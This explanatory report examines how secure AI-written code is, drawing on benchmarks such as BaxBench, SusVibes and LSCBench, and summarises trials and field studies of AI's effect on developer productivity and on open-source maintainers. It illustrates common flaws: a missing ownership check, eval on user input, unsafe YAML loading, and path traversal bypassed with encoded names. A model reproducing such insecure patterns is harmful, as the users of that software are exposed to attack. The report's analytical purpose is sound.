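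A small request shows how a model can write a flaw that it is able to find. Suppose a company asks an agent to let customers open an invoice on its website by entering the invoice number. The agent might write this:

```python
def show_invoice(user, number):
    return database.find_invoice(number)
```

The function returns the invoice whose number the customer enters, as requested, but it never checks who owns that invoice, so a customer who enters 1043 may get somebody else's. The request didn't mention ownership because the rule seemed too obvious to state, and a test that opens one of the customer's own invoices passes. A model asked to look for security flaws in this function would probably point out that the code never uses `user`.

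A model continues from the text in its context, so a request to find flaws makes it likely to describe attacks, while a request for a feature makes it likely to write code for that feature. The most likely code may be insecure because public code contains many insecure examples, partly because tutorials leave out checks to stay short. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this if the tests cover only features, because a version of `show_invoice` that checks who owns the invoice gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

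An agent also reads examples in the project it is working on, and Sun and colleagues measured how much these affect the security of the code it writes. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. The missing code was the same in both tasks, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one than in the other. The researchers then built each completed program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and withstood the attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

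In a separate experiment with 96 web applications, the gap was only 8 points. The insecure code in that experiment belonged to neighbouring programs that the agent didn't need. Agents apparently copy more from code they have to understand for the task.

In legacy code, an agent that follows the project's conventions can repeat an old mistake. If it adds 20 pages to a website that already has one function without an ownership check, like `show_invoice`, it may leave the check out of all 20. Following conventions is still usually good practice, and FrontierCode takes off points when an agent ignores them.

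### The share that works and the share that is secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies of GitHub's Copilot found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its completions where security mattered. Those studies used short pieces of code. Newer benchmarks require whole features or programs, and test separately whether the code works and whether an attack on it succeeds.

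*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of 28 small web applications, such as a forum and a store for credit card numbers. The models wrote each application in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers checked whether each program worked, then ran attacks that security experts had prepared for it. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for about 60% of the tasks, the most of any model. OpenAI's o3-mini had the largest share of programs that both worked and withstood every attack, at 35%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of a model's working programs.

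One of the 28 applications is a calculator that receives a sum as text. In Python, `eval(text)` calculates any sum in one line, but it also runs any other Python expression a visitor sends. A secure version has to check the text first. Secure calculators were about 15% longer than insecure ones. Across all applications the difference was about 6%, so the extra code is usually short.

Vero and colleagues also found that when o1 used less popular frameworks, its programs worked less often and a larger share of the working ones were vulnerable. A shortage of public examples therefore seems to reduce security as well as correctness, as the Stack Overflow heuristic would predict.

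*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects with an average of 236,000 lines. For each task, the researchers found a vulnerability that the maintainers had fixed, went back to the version before the fix and removed the affected feature. An agent then had to rewrite the feature from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best agent produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

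In one task, from the web framework Django, the agent wrote a password check that gave the right answer but returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could have used the difference in response time to learn which usernames existed. An ordinary test of the function's output would not reveal the flaw.

The security company Endor Labs runs tasks from SusVibes on newer agents. The table shows results from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

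| Model and agent, September 2026 | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% |

Endor Labs gives no credit for solutions that an agent looked up or evidently remembered from training. Without this rule, Opus 5 would have had the highest security score, 46.4%. The company also leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The software around the model also affects the score. Compagna (2026) reported in June, in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, that Fable 5 scored 29% on security with the Cursor agent.

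Endor Labs has a commercial reason to emphasise insecure code, but researchers without that interest found a similar gap between working and secure code. Wu and colleagues, from Alibaba and the National University of Singapore, built LSCBench from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. An agent has to replace a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, following instructions that never mention security. The six models tested produced working code for 73.6–91.3% of the 450 tasks, and working code that was also secure for 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best security score.

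Writing more code did not make the result less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when it had to rebuild a large part of a project, and nearly a third of its solutions to those tasks were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent that designs a module itself can choose where to put the checks, while the code around a single missing function may lead it to recreate the old flaw. This is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found about the effect of nearby insecure code.

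Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, reports much less progress. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* gives an average security pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models and describes that rate as stubbornly flat. An average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve. But even GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest cybersecurity model yet, scored only two percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. A model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws is not necessarily better at writing code without them.

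### Are people any better?

We can't tell from these scores whether models write more or less secure code than people do. SusVibes and LSCBench use only places where a programmer had written a vulnerability, and the researchers confirmed that the original code failed the security tests. The original programmers would therefore score 0% on these tasks, but only because the researchers chose tasks where they had failed. LSCBench also favours vulnerabilities whose fixes are large and spread over several files.

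*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) compared people and a model on the same data structures, cryptographic routines and LeetCode questions, and found the model's code less secure even when it worked. But the model tested is more than two years old, and exercises like these leave out most of what makes a large project hard to secure.

Counts of vulnerabilities in real AI-written code are difficult to interpret. They depend on knowing which code a model wrote, and even the Linux maintainers, who ask contributors to tag it, don't enforce this. Agents may get easier tasks, which would make their code look safer, or be used mostly in hurried projects with little review, which would make it look worse. AI-written code is also new, so there has been less time to find its vulnerabilities, and those in curl can go unnoticed for decades. A security company's count of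 flaws in "AI code" is therefore of little use unless the company compares machine-written and human-written changes of the same kind in the same project, after the same length of time.

### Rules that the request leaves out

The six models in LSCBench did much better with some kinds of vulnerability than others:

| Kind of vulnerability | Example | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
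| Files and paths | An uploaded archive that writes outside its folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | A visitor's text that the program runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | A data file that makes the program create harmful objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | `show_invoice` without an ownership check | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Accepting a negative payment | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetching a private internal address for a visitor | 2.4% |
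| Information exposure | A reply that includes another customer's details | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to what the agent has to know. Checking that an index is within a list is good programming practice, and the code itself shows that the check is needed. But the code does not show which data a reply may contain or which addresses a server must refuse to contact, so the agent has to work this out by considering who will use the program and how someone might attack it.

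On one of the Java tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file that imports archives of data in YAML, a common text format. It worked carefully, reading eleven other files before writing the code and adding 33 checks of its own, which exposed a bug that it then fixed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the YAML library's standard loading method, which creates any object specified in the file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

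Public examples can also introduce vulnerabilities. Security experts on the project read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 often reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A similar public example makes a model more likely to write working code, but it makes secure code more likely only if the example is secure.

### When a program keeps growing

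An agent that succeeds at 90% of single tasks may not keep 90% of programs sound as it extends them. Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark that measures how code deteriorates, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of the checkpoints but met the strict standard at only 16%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 74% and met the strict standard at 14%. For both models, something else failed at most of the checkpoints where the main features worked.

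These results help show what happens over a series of changes, which FrontierCode doesn't test because it evaluates one change at a time. They don't measure how many of the failures would matter to a user. A team that fixed each problem before adding the next feature would presumably get better results.

### What a mistake costs

If a model wrongly reports that `show_invoice` is vulnerable when another part of the website already checks who owns the invoice, a programmer spends ten minutes finding this out, and the product stays the same. If the function really is vulnerable and the model misses it, the flaw remains, as it would have without the search. But if a model writes the faulty function and nobody notices, customers can read each other's invoices. The company is then worse off for using the model, unless a programmer writing the function would have made the same mistake.

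This difference in harm supports the rule that checking is safer than writing, even if a model is equally accurate at both. If a model saves two hours on a feature and an undetected flaw would waste 200, having it write the code is worth the risk only if the chance of such a flaw is below 1%. A much higher chance is acceptable for one of Willison's games, where a flaw does almost no harm.

The rule fails when a clean report makes people less careful. Suppose a code change contains 100 flaws, of which people find 60% and a model finds 50%. People alone would leave 40 flaws. If the team stops reading the code because the model has checked it, 50 remain. If people and the model both check it and miss flaws independently, 20 remain.

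In tests that SC Media reported in 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot missed errors in insecure Java and C++ more than 30% of the time. They did best on common errors. In C, they detected 96% of expression errors and 84% of errors involving text. Sherman, a researcher, attributed this to the training data, which would contain the most examples of common errors. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the pattern matches the Stack Overflow heuristic.

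False alarms waste time, and acting on them can also make code less secure. Accepting one of OSS Scanner's suggestions would have added a vulnerability to curl.

Preventing mistakes in code that models write also takes time. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculated that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions in Endor Labs' test for about $10 each. Nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading all of them, so human review for the same test would cost roughly $7,800, more than eleven times the $672 that Endor Labs spent on the model.

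### Automatic patches

To patch software automatically, an agent has to find a flaw and then write code to remove it. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. They therefore supplied patches for about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found and three-fifths of the real ones, although 18 is a small sample.

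Newer models do well at similar work. On CyberBench, which tests finding and patching security bugs, Muse Wonder scored 80.4% in November and GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% (Vals AI, 2026). These scores are about twice the best security score in Endor Labs' test. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the higher scores is that asking an agent for a patch signals that there is a flaw to remove.

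On *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts. With four attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 79.2% of tasks.

A patch can pass its test and still leave the flaw in place. Suppose a website lets customers download files from one folder, and an attacker gets out of that folder by requesting `../passwords`, where the two dots mean the folder above. A patch that rejects any name containing `../` stops that request. But if the program decodes names after this check, the attacker can encode those characters as `%2e%2e%2f` and still get the file. Sun and colleagues therefore tested for this kind of flaw with ordinary, encoded and doubly encoded names, as well as backslashes and complete paths.

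Some existing tests are much weaker than that. Wu and colleagues started with ready-made tests for known vulnerabilities, but their experts found that many checked the program's text instead of its behaviour. A solution could sometimes pass just by including certain comments. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. People write incomplete fixes too, as Heelan did in his first fix for the Linux file-sharing code.

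Patching one function may also leave the same mistake in others. Those copies are exploitable, and an agent may imitate them the next time it adds a feature. Owners of old programs therefore have another reason to remove known flaws everywhere before letting agents extend the code.

### Asking for secure code

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with a sentence added to the request, telling the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

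| Model | Works, no reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the one-sentence reminder raised the share of code that was secure by 16 to 22 percentage points and hardly changed how much of the code worked. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but did not do so without being reminded. The reminder did little for information exposure and server-side request forgery, where the agent has to infer a rule. Endor Labs also tells agents to follow good security practice, so its scores already include the benefit of a general reminder.

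More elaborate instructions had mixed results in 2025. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a list of weaknesses and had it choose the relevant ones before it wrote any code. The share of its solutions that were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57% to 50%. It chose about seven weaknesses per task and still often missed the one that mattered. When the researchers told it the right kind of weakness, 15.1% of its solutions were secure.

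*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a newer BaxBench experiment in which the effect of security instructions varied between setups. Without security instructions, a model wrote 26 working applications out of 28, of which 17 were secure. With instructions written to match the security tests, 27 worked and 23 were secure. But when an agent wrote the same applications in another framework, Flask, those instructions reduced the number of working applications from 24 to 18 and secure ones from 18 to 15. Each run had only 28 applications, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

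Security advice helps models more when it addresses the relevant risk. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a model first analyses what could go wrong with a request. In one test with Python, 90.8% of the code was safe with this guidance, compared with 40.1% when the guidance concerned randomly chosen weaknesses. On BaxBench, the method improved security more than general instructions did, with a modest loss of working code.

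Sun and colleagues told agents to be careful not to copy bugs from neighbouring applications. Compared with telling them to follow the existing style, this reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3. But it also reduced the benefit of secure code, because the agents relied less on neighbouring code in general.

The best instruction for `show_invoice` states the missing rule, that customers may open only their own invoices. A programmer can add a test that logs in as one customer, requests another's invoice and expects a refusal. Agents handle requirements well when they are specified and checkable like this, but somebody still has to think of the rule.

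### A second model as reviewer

Different models avoid different vulnerabilities. In LSCBench, Fable 5 produced secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models did so for 198. Someone with all six solutions would still have to work out which were secure. A reviewer might do better than these figures suggest, because pointing out a flaw is easier than writing a whole solution without one.

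Suppose that 90 of 100 new features work and 65 of those are vulnerable, roughly as in LSCBench. If a reviewer found 70% of the flaws and the agent fixed those without breaking anything, about 20 features would still be vulnerable. The 70% comes from Sun and colleagues' test of agents on their own code, which covered only memory errors. The rate could be much lower for violations of rules that appear nowhere in the code, and a reviewer asked to search harder for them would probably raise more false alarms.

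### Safer languages and proof

A memory-safe language such as Rust helps whether a person or a model writes the code. The curl developers judge by hand whether each vulnerability would probably have been avoided in such a language. In December 2023, *Making it harder to do wrong* (2023) put the number of avoidable vulnerabilities at 61 of the 150 reported up to then, or about 41%. In 2026 the share was 17%. One likely reason for the drop is that fuzzers and memory checkers had already exposed many of the memory errors, while AI can also find logic errors that those tools miss.

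Memory safety is also where the models in LSCBench did best. A memory-safe language therefore removes the flaws that models already avoid most often and does nothing about a missing ownership check. It is still worth using for new code, since about two-thirds of the attempts failed even in that category. But the model has to write the language well, and Vero and colleagues found that o1 did relatively poorly in Rust.

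Some people expect programmers to stop reading code altogether soon. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) disputes an argument for this that its author heard repeatedly at a conference. According to this argument, people who resist language models are repeating the mistake some programmers made forty years ago, when they resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly, the language closest to machine code.

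The comparison with compilers is flawed because a published standard defines what a C program means, and a compiler has to produce machine code with that meaning. Compilers contain bugs, but a programmer can demonstrate one by showing that the output departs from the standard. No standard defines what an English request such as "let customers open their invoices" means. Both versions of `show_invoice` are reasonable readings of it, and no rule requires a model to choose the secure one, or to choose the same one each time.

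Formal proof can guarantee that code a model writes meets its specification. Someone states in a mathematical language what the program must do, and the model writes the code and a proof that it does so for every possible input. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. This checker rejects any faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

Formal proof suits software with an exact public definition. In the 2024 comparison of human and machine code, a model wrote an incorrect version of SHA-1, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint, that still compiled. Compilers accept valid code even if it calculates the wrong fingerprint, but an attempt to prove that this code matched the standard would have failed.

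For most business software, the hard part of proving code correct is writing the statement to be proved. Even the insecure version of `show_invoice` could be proved to always return the invoice with the requested number. The proof helps with security only if the statement also requires that the invoice belong to the user, and including that requirement in the original request might have prevented the flaw.

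## Measured effects on developers' speed and output

Benchmarks measure which tasks a model can complete, but not whether programmers get more done with its help. To measure that, researchers have to compare developers' work with what the same people would have produced without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If the Stack Overflow heuristic holds in real work, the gain should be largest on tasks that many people have already done in public.

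A randomised trial provides the missing comparison by deciding at random, for each task, whether the developer may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in speed. But trials are expensive and measure the effect only for the people and tasks in them. Usage records, such as the history of changes on GitHub, cover thousands of developers at their ordinary work, but these developers decide for themselves when to use AI. If they use it most in busy weeks, they will look more productive with it even if it has no effect. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that leaves no record, but they measure people's beliefs about AI's effect.

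### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known trial comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. For those tasks, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

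The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

Earlier trials with small, self-contained tasks gave the opposite result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers were asked to write a JavaScript web server as quickly as possible, some with GitHub's Copilot. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the gains in this trial and two others at 21–56%.

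Writing a web server in JavaScript is a very common programming exercise, so the heuristic predicts a large gain. It explains the slowdown in METR's trial less well, because the projects were public and the models may well have been trained on them. The developers knew why the code looked as it did and what the project would accept, which probably gave them an advantage that a model couldn't get from public text. They also had only moderate experience with AI tools, so they may have used them badly.

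### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
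| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. The larger problem is that, by their own account, between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

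A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks that benefit most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. AI cuts the total time from 100 hours to 69, or by 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that benefit most, the trial measures a cut from 70 hours to 63, or 10%.

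Other problems made the result harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off developers who disliked working without AI. Some people left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and didn't know how much time to record. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimate, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The trial also began before coding agents improved substantially in November 2025.

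Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but they measure only what people believe about their own productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. These answers can both be true, since a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day when the project hardly needed one.

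Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew that developers had misjudged their speed in the original trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people answered tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

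### New code, old code and rare languages

The most direct field test of the Stack Overflow heuristic comes from Stanford University. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) presented data from the code histories of more than 600 companies and 100,000 engineers. Most of the code was private.

Counting lines or pull requests would reward long-winded code, so the Stanford group had panels of 10 to 15 experts judge changes for quality, complexity and the time they would take to write. It then built a model to predict the panels' judgements from the code. The model's scores correlate with the experts' at above 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The group applied the model to every change and separately counted rework, meaning changes to recently written code.

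In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, a talk about the study, Denisov-Blanch said that AI increased the amount of code delivered by 30–40%, but that the rework needed to repair it reduced the average gain to 15–20%. At one company, pull requests rose by 14% after it adopted AI, but useful output rose by only 1% and rework was 2.6 times as high.

The slides divide the gain in productivity as follows:

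| Kind of work | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New project | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing code | 15–20% | 0–10% |
| Popular language, such as Python or Java | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Rare language, such as COBOL, Haskell or Elixir | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

On simple tasks, using a popular programming language adds about 20 percentage points, much as the heuristic predicts. The heuristic only partly fits the drop from new projects to existing code. A new project begins with parts that thousands of people have written before, such as a login page. Work on existing code depends more on facts about that one program, which the language's popularity doesn't provide.

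The figures are rough. The slides present them as "orientative guidelines", and another slide in the set gives 30–35% for simple tasks in new projects. The comparison of new and existing code covers 136 teams in 27 companies, far fewer companies than the headline number.

Denisov-Blanch said that people stop using AI if it helps only two times out of five. A gain near zero for rare languages may therefore mean that developers tried the tool and gave up, which supports the heuristic but doesn't measure how well the tool works. COBOL programs also tend to be old and large, so some of the effect of language may be an effect of age. Denisov-Blanch acknowledged that the reasons for the losses on complex tasks were unclear.

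The scoring model may also overrate AI-written code. The data end in early 2025, and later agents could write even Brainfuck once they had an interpreter. The penalty for a rare language is therefore probably smaller now, although nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current tools.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Newer evidence on old and new code comes from a study by He and colleagues, which followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, and set no limit on spending for AI tools. Denisov-Blanch co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of the Stanford work, but it uses a different method.

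Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, using AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so the method can't separate the effect of better AI from other causes.

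The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't splitting up their changes to meet the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was not statistically significant. This resembles the Stanford result. A lack of public examples is unlikely to explain the difference, because the oldest code is in Ruby and the newer code is in TypeScript, Python and Go, all of which are widely used. But the newer projects have more modern tools, which may account for some of it.

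The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it stayed the same, because a team reverts a change only when somebody notices a problem. For example, an invoice page that doesn't check whether the user owns the invoice could stay in use for years.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

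Heavy users of AI produced about three times as many pull requests after nine months, while light users produced no more than before. Some of the heavy users' increase may not be due to AI, because productive people may use it more simply because they have more to do. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Studies differ on whether experienced developers gain more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a study of 160,000 GitHub developers, using data to the end of 2024. In that study, the least experienced developers used AI most, but only seasoned developers became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. The largest increase, about 86%, was among managers, many of whom had previously written little code.

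### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the stages between a merged pull request and a program that somebody uses, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same week would have been a poor comparison because many were using AI privately.

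Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, the individual saved changes to a program, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect of all three together shrank steadily on the way to a release:

| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
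|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The amount of finished software could have increased by much less than the doubling that He and colleagues found, because they counted output only as far as pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not grown in any. A larger share of new apps found almost no users. These apps may be bad, or people may need longer to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, and a small program of that kind can be valuable with five users.

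Company records show a similar gap. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed items on the firms' task lists did not increase significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase above 12%. These effects are smaller than those in the GitHub data partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the agents.

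### The bottleneck calculation

A simple calculation explains much of the gap. Suppose it takes ten hours to make a company's customer import accept European dates. Writing the code takes four hours, and finding out which formats customers use, reviewing the change, testing it with real files and releasing it take the other six. If AI makes writing the code four times faster, that part takes one hour and the whole job takes seven hours instead of ten, which is about 1.4 times faster.

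In general, if writing takes a share *w* of the time and becomes *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *w*) + *w* ÷ *s*)

| Share of time spent writing | Writing 4 times faster | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |
| 25% | 1.23 times | 1.33 times |
| 40% | 1.43 times | 1.67 times |
| 80% | 2.50 times | 5.00 times |

The last column shows why improving code generation alone brings diminishing gains. Even if the code appeared instantly, the work on European dates would still take six hours. The first row may describe much of the work on legacy code, where a programmer can spend a day finding out what a function does and then change two lines. An 8% gain would be within the Stanford table's range for complex tasks in existing code.

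The formula assumes that the other work stays the same, but AI can add to it. If the reviewer needs an extra hour because the change is longer, the job takes eight hours and is only 1.25 times faster. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions almost doubled, according to a French report on their study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

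AI can also shorten the other six hours. An agent might test the import with a thousand old customer files while the programmer is at lunch. If it reduced those six hours to four, the job would take five hours, half the original time. In June 2026 Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but that checking, reviewing and securing it did, according to the publisher O'Reilly.

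None of these studies randomly assigned some developers to write with AI and others to check with it, so none directly tests the rule that models are better used for checking than for writing. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which people who used AI said it roughly halved their writing time and cut their review time by more than 40%. If they are right, the two savings are similar in percentage terms, but an hour saved on review may be worth more to a team whose finished changes are waiting for a reviewer.

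Faster work at every stage would still not explain why use of new apps is flat. People have no more time to use apps than before, and many already have an app for most purposes.

### Who pays for cheap contributions

A company that benefits from faster coding also pays for the extra review. In open source, the person who sends a change or a bug report often has no connection with the maintainer who has to read it. A contributor might spend five minutes having an agent write a patch that takes a volunteer an hour to assess. When such a patch took a day to write, that effort limited the number of patches sent.

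In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and said that some now receive hundreds at once. Handling 200 reports at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or more than twelve weeks for a volunteer with eight hours a week to spare. Many of the senders can't answer questions about the flaws they reported.

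Even a small number of AI-generated reports can be a burden. Stenberg counted two worthless AI submissions to curl in 2023, six in 2024 and 37 in 2025, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The quality of AI submissions has since improved greatly, but good reports also take time because somebody has to fix the bugs.

In the Linux Foundation survey of 234 people, maintainers and contributors estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was nearly a third, and maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. The software company Red Hat paid for the survey, according to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026). The estimates are people's impressions, and they count low-quality and AI-generated pull requests together, so they don't show how much of the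 AI-generated code was bad.

Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. The number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers merged few of them and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed that they used AI. Maintainers usually gave no reason for the label, and some relied on a feeling that the code looked machine-written, so they may have rejected some sound changes. The decline since May could mean that contributions have improved, or that maintainers have stopped labelling slop.

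One maintainer's experience suggests that AI-written fixes have improved. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for displaying text terminals, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that early AI fixes covered up symptoms and were not worth merging, but that within about a year most were roughly right. Users used to send him bug reports, which he fixed if he had a free evening. Now many send a fix, which saves him work even if he has to correct it.

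The maintainer still meets contributors who paste his review comments into a chatbot and paste back its answer. He is then reviewing a model's code through a person who adds nothing, and could get the same result faster by using the model directly.

Users and contributors probably gain most, because users get more fixes without paying for them and contributors can now repair programs they don't fully understand. AI companies also gain, since they sell the tokens. Maintainers benefit when a good patch replaces their own work, but bad patches interrupt that work. Three-quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help assess the submissions they receive.

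Open-source projects rarely get more money for the extra review work that AI creates. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, who compare the income of two foundations. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million.

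GitHub now lets maintainers temporarily restrict who can interact with a project. This reduces the queue, but it can shut out newcomers with useful fixes. Most maintainers in the survey agreed that AI made it easier for newcomers to take part, but more said that new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less. Instead of restricting access, a project can require a working reproduction with every bug report, so that the sender does some of the checking.
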